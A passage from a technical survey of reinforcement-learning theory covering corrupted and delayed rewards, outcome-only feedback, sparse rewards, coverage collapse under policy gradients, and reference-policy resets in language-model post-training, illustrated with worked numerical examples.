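The last bound allows an average loss of 0.015 per episode at C = 50 and 0.51 at C = 5,000. The second figure is more than the robot would lose by cleaning half the room every time. An adversary with a budget of 5,000 can cause such a failure by lowering the average reading for a full clean by 0.3 in every episode. This uses only 3,000 of the budget and makes the two actions look equally good, however the robot explores.

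All three results allow the adversary to change transitions as well as rewards. If it changes only rewards, a bound of order √T + C is simpler to prove. Some algorithms have regret of order √T, measured in the changed rewards, even when the reward function changes arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Measuring regret in the intended rewards instead adds the reward error on the best policy and on the learned one, by the identity that splits the designer's loss into three parts. Each error totals at most C over the run, so the intended regret is at most of order √T + 2C.

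Large problems are harder. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Wei and colleagues' efficient algorithm has regret of order √((1+C)T), or about 714 at C = 50. Their algorithm with regret of order √T + C is impractical to run.

### Errors in every sample of one action

Neither limit applies to a camera that always reads 1 when the robot covers it. If the robot covers the camera in 1% of episodes, only about 1% of all readings are false, but every reading for that action is false, so its trimmed mean and median are both 1. The theorems for the contamination model don't apply here because they assume that genuine samples outnumber false ones for each state and action.

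The budget model fails for a different reason. Wei and colleagues measure an episode's corruption by at least the largest change in any policy's expected return, whether or not the learner follows that policy. The false reading adds 1 to the total corruption C in every episode, even those where the robot cleans the room. After 10,000 episodes, C is 10,000 and the bound exceeds the largest possible regret.

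## Rewards that arrive late or only at the end

A correct reward can still reach the learner late. The word "delay" covers four separate problems:

- An action's consequences may come later. A cleaning robot that skips charging in the morning stops halfway through a room in the afternoon.
- The report of a reward may come after later episodes have begun. The owner inspects the rooms only at the end of the week.
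- The learner may see the state late, or its actions may take effect late. The robot steers by a camera image that is half a second old.
- The learner may receive one total for a whole episode and no rewards for the separate steps.

None of these changes an episode's return. If the learner accounts for the delay correctly, both reward errors in the designer's loss are zero and only the optimisation error remains. Seeing the state late also lowers the return that the best policy can earn.

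### Consequences that come later

The Bellman equation accounts for delayed consequences, so Q-learning converges to the right values however long the gap between an action and its reward, though the gap affects how fast it converges. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions produced a later reward, and learning algorithms differ in how far back they carry a reward in one update.

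Q-learning moves each estimate towards the estimate for the next step. Suppose an episode always runs through the same 50 steps and ends with a reward of 1, with no discounting and all estimates starting at 0. The reward's effect on the estimates moves back one step per episode. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the first step stays at exactly 0 for 49 episodes and takes about 500 to reach half its correct value. A learner that instead moves every estimate towards the observed return reaches half the correct value in 7 episodes.

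The whole-episode update is faster here because nothing in the example is random. Its target has no bias from wrong estimates, but it includes the noise from every later step. If each of the 50 steps adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the return has a variance of 50. By the two-standard-error rule used earlier, detecting a gap of 0.3 between two actions takes about 4,400 samples of each, compared with 89 when the target includes only one step's noise.

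An n-step update adds up the next n observed rewards and uses an estimate for everything after them. With n = 10, information about a reward moves back ten steps per episode, but the target contains ten steps of noise. Longer updates are also a problem for Q-learning because the observed rewards depend on the learner's later actions, including exploratory ones. Their average therefore reflects the policy the learner followed rather than the best policy.

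GRPO uses whole-episode updates because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. Only averaging over many responses can identify which tokens mattered.

### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019) changes when the learner receives the reward. It trains a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, to predict an episode's return from the states and actions so far. The reward for each step is then the change in that prediction.

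For example, a robot picks up a key at the first step half of the time. If it has the key, it can open a door 49 steps later and earn a reward of 1; otherwise it earns 0. The predicted return starts at 0.5, rises to 1 if the robot picks up the key or falls to 0 if it doesn't, and then stays the same. The new rewards are therefore +0.5 or −0.5 at the first step and 0 at all the others. Adding the initial 0.5 to the first reward restores the original totals of 1 and 0, and the robot can now learn to pick up the key immediately from a one-step update.

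The method's main theorem is that redistributing rewards leaves the best policies unchanged as long as every episode keeps its total reward, because every policy then has the same expected return as before. This holds even when the network predicts badly, provided that the learner receives the leftover prediction error at the end of the episode. If the predictions are exact, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero at every step, so the actions in a state can be compared by their immediate rewards alone.

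The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will learn exact predictions, or specify how many episodes that would take. It applies to undiscounted returns. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, moving a reward of 1 from step 50 to step 1 raises its discounted value from 0.61 to 1, which could change which policy is best.

### Reports that arrive after later episodes have begun

Suppose the feedback from episode k arrives d_k episodes late, and let D be the total delay over K episodes. How much the delays slow learning depends mainly on whether the reward distribution stays the same throughout.

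If the environment does not change, old feedback is as informative as new feedback. With a constant delay of 100 episodes, the learner gets no feedback for the first 100 episodes and then stays 100 episodes behind a learner without delay. When returns lie between 0 and 1, the delay therefore adds at most about 100 to the regret, however long the run.

*Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2021) proves a similar result for independent, identically distributed random delays τ with a finite mean E[τ]. A report from i episodes ago is still missing with probability P(τ > i). These probabilities sum to at most E[τ], so on average no more than about E[τ] reports are missing at any time. With a mean delay of 100 and 10,000 episodes, the paper's bound implies that, with 95% probability, the number of missing reports stays below about 160 throughout.

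One of the two methods, lazy updating, changes the policy only when the number of observed visits to some state-action pair at some step has grown by a fixed proportion. The number of policy changes therefore grows only logarithmically with K. At each change about E[τ] reports are missing, and each of those episodes can add at most H, the number of steps, to the regret. The extra regret is of order H²SA·E[τ], up to logarithms. The other method updates whenever a report arrives. It did best in the paper's simulations on a chain of 30 states, although its proven bounds are often worse.

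The extra term grows at most logarithmically with K, but it can be large. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a mean delay of 100, it is 400,000, which is the most the learner could lose in 40,000 episodes. *A Reduction-based Framework for Sequential Decision Making with Delayed Feedback* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) lowers it to H(H + log log K)·E[τ], or roughly 12,000 for 10,000 episodes of the same task, by starting from algorithms that change policy even more rarely. A second version of the bound uses a quantile of the delay instead of the mean. If half of all reports arrive within m episodes, the main term doubles and m replaces E[τ], so the guarantee holds even when the mean delay is infinite.

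### Why the total delay can sit under a square root

Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, let an adversary choose both the delays and a new reward function for every episode. Regret compares the learner with the best single policy over the whole run. If the learner knows the transitions and eventually sees each episode's whole reward function, the best achievable regret is of order H√(K+D), up to logarithms, where H is the episode length, K is the number of episodes and D is the total delay.

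The square root comes from the choice of step size η, which sets how far each report moves the policy. A small η makes the learner slow to leave its starting policy, at a cost of about 1/η. With a large η, every missing report leaves the policy further from where it would be without delay, by an amount proportional to η. The report on episode k is missing for d_k episodes, so the number of missing reports, added up over all episodes, is D. Leaving out H and logarithms, the total is

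regret ≈ 1/η + η(K + D)

Setting η = 1/√(K+D) makes both terms √(K+D).

No algorithm can avoid regret of order √D, where D is the total delay, when an adversary can change the rewards. With a constant delay d, the adversary can keep each reward function for d episodes and replace it just as the first feedback about it arrives. The learner then makes only K/d separate decisions, each of which applies for d episodes. Regret over n decisions is of order √n, and each decision counts d times, so the total is of order d·√(K/d) = √(dK) = √D.

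The table compares the bounds for a delay of 100 per episode, keeping only K and the delay. Over 10,000 episodes, D is 1,000,000.

| Rewards | Delay | Regret bound | 10,000 episodes | 1,000,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution throughout | None | √K | 100 | 1,000 |
| Same distribution throughout | Random, mean 100 | √K + E[τ] | 200 | 1,100 |
| Change arbitrarily | Adversarial, average 100 | √(K+D) | 1,005 | 10,050 |

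When rewards come from a fixed distribution, the delay doubles the regret over 10,000 episodes but adds only 10% over a million. When rewards change, it multiplies the regret by about ten over either number of episodes. Despite the delay, the learner's average loss per episode relative to the best fixed policy goes to zero.

The changing rewards, not the adversary's control of the delays, force the square root. Lancewicki and colleagues show that when only the delays are adversarial, the delay again adds a separate term of order H²S times the longest delay.

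For a constant delay of 100 episodes, a simpler method rotates episodes among 101 copies of an ordinary algorithm, so that each copy receives its last report before its next turn. This also gives a bound of 1,005. But the number of copies depends on the longest delay, so a single report that is 5,000 episodes late would raise the bound to about 7,100. Lancewicki and colleagues instead ignore any report later than a cut-off β. At most D/β episodes can be that late, which limits the loss from ignoring them.

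Learners usually see only the rewards on the path they took. For this case, the 2020 paper's regret bound is of order (K+D)^(2/3), which exceeds 10,000 in the example and so guarantees nothing. *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) reduced the bound to order √(K+D).

The learner has to estimate rewards it didn't see, so it divides each observed reward by the probability of the action that revealed it. Suppose it took an action with probability 1% and received a reward of 1, which gives an estimate of 100. By the time the reward is reported, the policy may choose that action half of the time, so a noisy estimate this large can move the policy far in the wrong direction. *Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov, 2023) multiplies the estimate by the old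 probability divided by the larger of the old and new probabilities, which reduces it to 2 in this example.

Their delay term is H³√D, which does not depend on the number of states or actions, while Jin and colleagues' best one is (HSA)^(1/4)·H√D. Ignoring constants, H³√D is smaller only if SA exceeds H⁷, which is 10 million for episodes of 10 steps. This range appears much narrower than the one they give for their own bound, which they present as better when delays are significant and states far outnumber steps, as they expect in almost every application. The stronger practical argument for their method is that it needs only local updates to the policy, whereas Jin and colleagues' method has to solve a large optimisation problem in every episode.

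### When the learner sees the state late

If the agent observes the state d steps late, its latest observation no longer contains everything it needs to choose the next action. A robot that sees where it was five steps ago also needs to know how it has moved since. Treating the old state as the current one breaks the Markov property, the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the convergence proofs for Q-learning no longer apply.

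Adding the last d actions to the state restores it. The augmented state at time t is

(s₍t−d₎, a₍t−d₎, …, a₍t−1₎)

When the learner takes action a₍t₎, the next observation s₍t−d+1₎ depends only on s₍t−d₎ and a₍t−d₎, which are both in the augmented state. The list of actions then drops its oldest entry and gains a₍t₎. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the earlier guarantees apply. Late execution works the same way, except that the augmented state consists of the current state and a queue of d actions that have not yet taken effect.

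Augmentation increases the number of states from S to S·Aᵈ. With 10 original states and 4 actions, this gives 10 · 4⁵ = 10,240 states at d = 5 and more than 10 million at d = 10. Plain Q-learning's sample bound grows in proportion to the number of states, so at d = 5 it rises by a factor of 1,024.

The learner can avoid most of these samples by estimating the probabilities for the original 40 state-action pairs and then computing a policy, because the augmented process has no other unknown probabilities. Computing the policy is still hard, since planning with late observations takes time exponential in d, as Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour note. Late reports do not cause this problem, because the learner still acts on the current state.

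If delays are random, the augmented state must also include the age of the newest observation. If that age is at most 5 and follows a Markov process, the example has 10 · (1 + 4 + … + 4⁵) = 13,650 augmented states. *Markov Decision Processes with Delays and Asynchronous Cost Collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) proves that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent constant delays and a class of random ones. *Efficient RL with Impaired Observability* (2023) proves regret of order √(SAK) for random delays, up to factors polynomial in the length of the episode, so learning need not become exponentially harder.

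Regret in that result compares the learner with the best policy that has the same delayed information. Suppose a state switches between two values with probability 10% at each step, and an action earns 1 if it matches the current value. A policy that sees the state immediately earns 1 per step. If the policy sees the state five steps late, the value it sees matches the current one only about 66% of the time, so no policy with that delay can average more than about 0.66 per step.

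### One reward for a whole episode

Outcome feedback gives the learner only the total reward, R = r(s₁,a₁) + … + r(s_H,a_H), while process feedback gives the reward for each step. The learner can't tell from the total which step went wrong, and many researchers have paid for step-by-step labels of reasoning because they expected learning from outcomes to need far more data.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that this expectation is largely wrong for a fixed dataset. The method splits the data in two. On the first half, it uses least squares to find the step rewards whose totals best fit the observed totals. It then fills in step rewards on the second half and runs any algorithm made for process feedback.

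The guarantee depends on coverage. Let C be the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often the policy of interest visits a state-action pair and how often the data do. With n episodes, totals between 0 and 1, and a finite class of candidate reward functions that contains the true one, the error in any policy's estimated return is at most of order

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(number of candidates/δ) / n)

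with probability at least 1−δ. The number of episodes needed for error ε therefore grows as H³C/ε². Process feedback also needs C/ε² in the worst case, so losing the step rewards costs at most a polynomial factor in H.

A cruder analysis would compare the probabilities of whole episodes, which can give an exponentially worse bound. Suppose the data come from a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 50 steps, the state records only the step number, and the target policy always takes the first action. The target policy is twice as likely as the data policy to take the first action at each step, so C = 2 and H³C is 250,000. But it is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as likely to take the first action at all 50 steps.

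Reward errors can cancel in an episode's total, for example when the reward is too high early and too low later. The proof uses the Markov property to rule out the harmful cases. Given the state at step h, what happened before it and what happens after it are independent in the data, so the variance of the total error is the sum of the two parts' variances. If the total error is always close to zero, each part must be nearly constant. A state that appears often in the data may have an error of +0.3 before it and −0.3 after it, but those amounts are nearly the same for every path through the state. A new policy that joins an old beginning to a different ending at that state therefore still gets a total error near zero. States without this property are rare in the data, and a new policy visits them at most C times as often as the data does.

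The fitted step rewards may therefore be individually wrong and still rank policies correctly. The ranking is reliable only for policies that the data cover. The basic version of the theorem requires the data to cover every policy the algorithm might choose. A more pessimistic algorithm, which fits a separate reward function for each policy, requires them to cover only the best policy.

The result is much less useful for language models. The state is usually the whole text so far, so the last state contains the whole episode, and Jia and colleagues note that state-action coverage then reduces to coverage of whole responses. The two kinds of feedback remain comparable under the theorem, but the amount of data required can be exponential in the length of the response. The gains are larger in tasks such as robotics, where many paths lead to the same state.

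Many developers build step rewards from outcomes by completing a partial solution several times and recording how often it succeeds. That success rate is a Q-value, and Jia and colleagues prove that using Q-values as rewards can lose at least a third of the achievable return. For example, suppose one route earns 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, while another earns 0 and then 0.6. The Q-values are 1 and 0 along the first route, which sum to 1, and 0.6 and 0.6 along the second, which sum to 1.2. The second route has the higher sum even though it earns less, because its 0.6 reward is counted at both steps.

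Advantages avoid the double counting. If the policy that completes the solutions picks the two routes equally often, its expected return is 0.8, so the advantages at the first step are +0.2 and −0.2, and those at the second are 0. In general, the expected sum of one policy's advantages along another policy's path equals the difference between their expected returns. Maximising that sum therefore gives the same best policy as maximising the original reward, whichever policy the advantages are computed from.

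### Exploring with outcomes only

A learner that gathers its own data can't assume coverage in advance. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) use a related quantity called coverability, which is the C of the best possible dataset for all the policies under consideration. They prove that about C·d·H³/ε² episodes suffice, where d measures the complexity of the functions the learner uses to represent rewards and values. This is within a factor of about H of a standard result for process feedback. The functions must be able to represent the true rewards and values, and the result of applying the Bellman equation to any candidate.

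The order of the steps matters more here than with a fixed dataset. Fitting a reward function first and then exploring with it can fail permanently, because a wrong reward may keep the learner in a region where it never sees the data that would correct it. The algorithm therefore chooses the reward and value functions together, as an optimistic pair that still fits the observed totals. This computation is hard in general, but when transitions are deterministic, a value function alone implies the total for every path, so the learner can drop the separate reward function and solve a simpler problem.

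Learning from outcome feedback can also take exponentially more episodes than learning from process feedback. Chen, Jia and colleagues construct two-step tasks with known transitions, in which each reward is a simple function of d features. With process feedback, about d²/ε² episodes are enough to get within ε of the best return. With outcome feedback only, any algorithm that reliably gets within 0.1 of the best return needs a number of episodes exponential in d.

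Adding the two rewards together can hide the information that each gives separately. Suppose an action is a direction in many dimensions, and x measures how closely it matches an unknown best direction, with 1 for a perfect match. The first reward rises with x. The second falls by the same amount until x reaches 0.5, then stays level. A learner that sees the first reward can find the best direction in a modest number of trials. If it sees only the total, it gets the same reward for every action with x below 0.5, and in 100 dimensions fewer than one random direction in 250,000 has x above 0.5.

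This does not contradict the positive result, because no dataset of reasonable size covers every direction in 100 dimensions, so C is exponential in such tasks. With process feedback, the learner succeeds by extrapolating from a few directions to all the others, but summing the rewards destroys the pattern it extrapolates from.

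## Sparse rewards and the need for coverage

A reward is sparse for a policy if nearly every episode under that policy earns the same return, usually zero. Sparse rewards differ from delayed ones. An exam score is delayed until the end of a course, but it isn't sparse, because every student gets one and the scores differ. A slot machine that pays out immediately, but only on one pull in a million, gives a sparse reward because most players never win.

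Whether a reward is sparse depends on the policy. A checker that rewards only complete proofs gives plenty of information to a model that already proves half of its theorems, but almost none to a model that proves one in a million. A sparse reward can still be exactly right, in which case both reward errors in the designer's loss are zero and the only difficulty is the optimisation error.

### A lock with twenty steps

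Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions. Opening it gives a reward of 1, and a wrong choice ends the episode with a reward of 0. A learner that chooses at random opens the lock with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes.

Q-learning's convergence theorem holds for this lock. Random choices reach every position infinitely often, so with suitable step sizes the estimates converge to the right values with probability 1. But every estimate stays at 0 until the first success, which takes 1,048,576 episodes on average and changes only the estimate for the last position. The estimate for the second-to-last position changes when the learner next reaches the last position, after another 524,288 episodes on average, and so on back to the start. If the learner keeps choosing at random, its estimates favour the right action at every position after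 about 2.1 million episodes on average. For a lock with 40 steps, this takes over two trillion episodes.

The same reward is easy to learn from if a simulator can start the learner at any position. The learner tries all 40 combinations of position and action once per round. With a step size of 1, information about the reward moves back one position per round, so 20 rounds, or 800 samples, are enough. The finite-time bounds for Q-learning given earlier assume a simulator of this kind. Without one, the number of samples needed depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the learner's behaviour gives to what a good policy would do.

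### Optimism about untried actions

A learner can improve its own coverage by seeking out actions it has not tried. R-max, an algorithm from the early 2000s, plans as if any action it has taken fewer than m times in a state leads to the highest possible reward from then on. Nothing in the lock is random, so m = 1 is enough. In each failed episode, the learner then tries a wrong action for the first time. There are only 20 wrong actions, so R-max fails at most 20 times.

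When transitions are random, trying an action once reveals little about its effects. UCRL2 therefore keeps a confidence interval around every estimated reward and transition probability, and follows the policy that would be best in the most favourable environment consistent with those intervals. Many later algorithms get a similar effect with less computation by using the exploration bonuses described earlier.

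An optimistic learner's estimate of its policy's return is at least as high as the best achievable return, so a policy that earns the estimated return is close to the best policy. If the policy earns less, it must have visited states and actions that the learner had overrated, and those visits make the estimates more accurate. Each state and action can therefore cause such a shortfall only a limited number of times.

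Algorithms of this kind reach the best achievable worst-case regret, which is of order √(SAH³K) over K episodes of H steps, up to logarithms. Reducing the average loss to ε per episode therefore takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. The lock needs only two states at each step, "still going" and "failed", so ε = 0.1 gives 3.2 million episodes. This is more than random play needs, because the bound covers every task of this size, including some that are far harder for an optimistic algorithm than the lock. But doubling the lock's length multiplies the bound by only 8, to about 26 million, while random play needs about a million times as many episodes to succeed.

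The bound is polynomial in the number of states, which helps only if the learner can recognise a state it has seen before. If the lock gave no sign of a mistake until all 20 choices were complete, every sequence of choices would be a separate state. No algorithm could then do better than trying the sequences one by one, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average. A language model whose verifier checks only the final answer faces much the same problem, unless something it learns from one response carries over to others.

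### Why the policy gradient vanishes

Policy-gradient methods usually have no such bonus and learn only from what the current policy does. Suppose a single parameter z sets the log-odds of success, and a success earns a reward of 1. The gradient of expected reward with respect to z is then p(1−p), where p is the probability of success. This gradient is 0.25 at p = 1/2, but about 0.000001 at the lock's success probability of one in a million.

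Estimating the gradient from samples makes this worse, because with rewards of 0 and 1 the estimate is zero unless the batch contains a correct response (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*). A batch of 1,000 attempts at the lock contains a success about 0.1% of the time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises the exact gradient a thousandfold, to √(p(1−p)), or about 0.001. But a group of 64 responses still contains a success only 0.006% of the time, and in a group without one, all the advantages are zero.

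The same scarcity can protect a designer from a defective reward. For example, one model never exploited an error planted in its verifier because it never wrote "python".

### Exponential time with exact gradients

Exact gradients would remove the sampling problem, but convergence can still be extremely slow. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, study a table of scores in which the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its score. The learner starts with equal probabilities for all actions, and its starting state is equally likely to be any of the S states, so no state lacks coverage at the start. For discount factors above 0.96 and step sizes η below (1−γ)²/5, they construct a task with at most three actions per state in which the learner needs at least

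(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates to bring its average loss down to 0.07, where c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the effective horizon.

The task is a chain of primary states, each attached to many auxiliary ones. The number of primary states is proportional to the effective horizon. The first two primary states each need at least S/η updates to approach their optimal values. From the third onwards, the number of updates a state needs is at least about the 1.5th power of the number needed by the state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if the first state took 1,000 updates, the third would need at least about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million, the seventh 13 billion and the ninth over 10¹⁵.

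Delays can compound like this because an action's value depends on what the policy does afterwards. Suppose the best action in one state leads to a second state where the policy still performs badly. The action then looks worse than its alternatives, and training lowers its probability. Once the policy improves in the second state, the action has a positive advantage, but its score rises at a rate proportional to its probability, which is now small. Recovery takes longer if the policy was slower to improve in the second state, because the action's probability had more time to fall.

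The natural policy gradient removes that factor, so a rare action with a large advantage gains score as fast as a common one. With exact gradients, it needs on the order of 1/((1−γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the practical success of PPO, which builds on the same idea. However, this count excludes the sampling needed when exact gradients aren't available, since the learner must then take a rare action before it can estimate that action's advantage.

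The theorem describes a worst case and requires at least on the order of (1−γ)⁻⁶ states, which is 10¹² at γ = 0.99. It rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence but does not show that ordinary tasks converge this slowly.

### Base-model coverage and running time

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a base model already trained on large amounts of text. If the base model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, the reward is not very sparse. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) ask how much an algorithm depends on the base model's existing ability. They separately count how many responses the algorithm requests a reward for and how many it samples from the model.

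The goal is the policy π_β that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between the probability under π_β and the probability under the base model. A large C means that the base model rarely produces something that the target policy produces often. They prove that in the worst case any algorithm that uses the model only by sampling from it must draw at least on the order of

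min( C, exp(R/β) )

responses, where R is the maximum reward. The running time is at least as long. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from every policy in the class it is training, and even when the policies are simple, with log-probabilities that are linear in d known features apart from the base model's contribution and normalisation.

The second term appears because a strong KL penalty keeps the target policy close to the base model. We can treat opening the 20-step lock as a single response that the base model gives with probability 1/2²⁰. With β = 0.1, C is about 22,000, but the target policy opens the lock only 2% of the time. With β = 0.05, the target policy opens it 99.8% of the time, and C is about a million. A stronger penalty can make the target policy easier to find, but only by making it open the lock less often.

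Learning from few reward queries does not require coverage. An earlier algorithm, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to its training objective and needs on the order of d²/ε² reward queries, whatever the base model covers. However, nobody knows whether its objective can be optimised in polynomial time. Online DPO, a common method that only samples from the current policy, needs as many reward queries as the coverage bound in the worst case.

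Foster and colleagues also present SpannerSampling, an algorithm that needs few reward queries and a number of samples polynomial in C. It draws extra responses from the base model while exploring and uses them to narrow the search. They prove that algorithms that explore only with the policies they are training cannot match this in polynomial time. Under further assumptions, exploring one token at a time requires coverage of single tokens rather than whole responses. For a base model that gets each of the lock's 20 choices right half the time, this would reduce the relevant ratio from about a million to 2.

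### Adding and removing the target behaviour

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of coverage by training models to produce a particular film quotation. The reward was sparse because a response earned it only if it contained the whole quotation. To vary coverage, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the quotation more often and another to avoid it before starting reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of responses with the quotation before and after training, from 10,000 samples.

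| Model | Quotation added | Unmodified | Quotation suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75 → 99.6 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04 → 98.7 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96 → 92.5 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

The largest model learned nothing without modification, while the smallest reached 92.5% after fine-tuning had taught it the behaviour. How often a model showed the behaviour at the start of reinforcement learning therefore mattered more than its size. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps, then improved rapidly.

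The results don't establish a threshold below which learning is impossible. Clay and colleagues write that the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but the share of its responses containing the quotation rose about twentyfold, from 0.48% to 10.0%. Initially, about one response in 208 contained the quotation, so a longer run or larger batches might well have succeeded.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. When the model was first fine-tuned on the answer, sparse rewards raised its accuracy from 26.6% to 85.9%. Without fine-tuning, they raised it only from 3.9% to 10.2%, or from 5 to 13 correct answers out of 128, a gain of about two standard errors. Partial credit for intermediate steps raised the accuracy of the model that had not been fine-tuned to 92.2%, though such shaping has its own conditions.

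Both tasks have a single target, so the model cannot learn from easier examples. In ordinary training, success on easy prompts may raise the success rate on harder ones. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that mixing easy and hard problems can allow this progress when the problems combine several reasoning steps.

### How coverage can fall while reward rises

Good coverage at the start may not last, because a policy-gradient learner samples from a policy that keeps changing. Huang and colleagues measure a policy's coverage by the expected number of attempts until its first optimal response, averaged over prompts. For each prompt, this number is 1 divided by the probability of an optimal response, so lower is better. They prove that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, can make the average grow exponentially while expected reward rises at every step, which they call coverage collapse.

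The example has one prompt, and ε is the loss that the designer will accept. The best response has reward 1 and starting probability 1/6, and the second best has reward 1−3ε and starting probability 1/3. The remaining half of the probability is spread evenly over about 1/ε responses with reward 0. Each response has its own score, and the learner follows exact gradients, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters can cause the failure.

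Let p, q and b be the probabilities of the best response, the second best and all the others combined. If ε is tiny, the expected reward is close to 1−b, so both good responses have an advantage of about b. A response's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is about pb for the best response and qb for the second best. The second best starts twice as likely, so its score rises twice as fast and its lead keeps growing. Each zero-reward response is so unlikely that its score barely moves.

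Under these approximations, the ratios b/p and b/q both fall at the rate b², so the difference between them stays at its starting value of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. As the second-best response takes over, b/q goes to zero and b/p approaches 1.5. The best response is then only two thirds as likely as all the worthless ones together, and it disappears along with them:

| Best response | Second best | All others | Expected reward | Attempts per best response |
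|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 0.50 | 6 |
| 14.3% | 57.1% | 28.6% | 0.71 | 7 |
| 5.4% | 86.0% | 8.6% | 0.91 | 19 |
| 0.65% | 98.4% | 0.98% | 0.99 | 154 |
| 0.07% | 99.8% | 0.10% | 0.999 | 1,504 |

The stall at a mediocre output under a correct reward, described earlier, arises in the same way. The 3ε difference eventually favours the best response, but by then that response's probability is so small that its score hardly changes. Huang and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, reaching a loss of ε and staying there takes at least (2/(315α))·exp(1/(16ε)) updates, where α is the step size, at most 0.2. For ε = 0.001, this is more than 10²⁵ updates. Drawing 26 responses from the base model and keeping the one with the highest reward would find the best response 99% of the time.

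A KL penalty towards the base model helps, but not enough. Its weight β must be below about 2.2ε, since otherwise even the best penalised policy would lose more than ε. A penalty that weak has little effect until the best response is extremely rare. Training then needs at least exp(1/(4√ε))/(630α√ε) updates. This minimum is about 680 for ε = 0.001 but 57 billion for ε = 0.0001, where the probability of the best response falls below one in ten billion during training.

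GRPO's division by the standard deviation would not prevent the collapse in this example. With a single prompt, exact gradients and no penalty or clipping, the division only changes how fast the policy moves along the same path.

In the example, a policy stuck on the second-best response loses only 3ε, or 0.003 when ε = 0.001, so the exponential bounds describe how long the learner takes to close a very small gap. Huang and colleagues also ran a version with a gap of 0.2 and a starting probability of 1/16 for the best response. With a penalty for moving away from the base model, REINFORCE first reached an expected reward of 0.99 after 7,364 updates, which is slow but far from exponential.

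### Resetting the reference policy

A stronger penalty would preserve coverage, but with a fixed reference it also limits how good the policy can become. In the one-prompt example with β = 1, the best penalised policy earns only about 0.73. Huang and colleagues therefore keep the penalty strong but update the reference, replacing it with the current policy at the start of each training round.

The exact solution of one round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, each response's probability is proportional to its base-model probability times exp(t·r/β). The best response's probability rises relative to every other response's in every round, so coverage never gets worse. The loss after t rounds is at most β·log(C₀)/t, where C₀ is the base model's coverage number, which is 6 in the example. With β = 1 and ε = 0.001, ten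 rounds raise the best response's probability from 16.7% to 34% and bring expected reward to 0.998. Under REINFORCE, the best response's probability has fallen below 1% by the time expected reward reaches 0.99.

In practice, gradient steps have to approximate each round's solution, and they still favour whichever good response is more common. But if the second-best response becomes more common relative to the best one during a round, the penalty pulls their ratio back towards its starting value, and at β = 1 this pull is strong enough to matter. In the version with a gap of 0.2, training reached an expected reward of 0.99 after 2,911 updates when the reference was reset every 100 updates, and after 520 when it was reset every 10.

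For T rounds, the formal guarantee requires each round's KL divergence from the exact solution to be at most 1/(64·C₀·T²·log(eT)), which is about 3 in ten billion for 1,000 rounds and C₀ = 6. Every policy along the way then produces optimal responses at least half as often as the base model, on at least 82% of prompts. If rewards and log-probabilities are linear in the same features, a version of PPO without clipping meets this requirement in a total of order C₀/ε³ updates, ignoring logarithms and the scale of the features. The guarantee doesn't cover typical training runs, which take only one to four gradient steps per batch and often omit the penalty. The theory also treats each response as a single choice rather than a sequence of tokens.

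Some developers, including those of DeepSeek-R1, already reset the reference. Resets have a drawback when the observed reward is defective, because the penalty then limits only how far the policy moves in one round, not how far it ends up from the base model.

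## How wrong a reward may be

The size of a reward error is by itself a poor guide to the harm it does. Doubling every reward makes nearly all of them wrong but changes no decision, while a wrong reward for a single rare action can ruin the learned behaviour.

### Changes that keep the best policy

Suppose the observed reward is r̃ = a·r* + b, where a > 0. In a task without a fixed end, every policy's return becomes a times its intended return plus b/(1−γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. The average reward from a verifier with random errors has this form, with a = J and b equal to the false positive rate.

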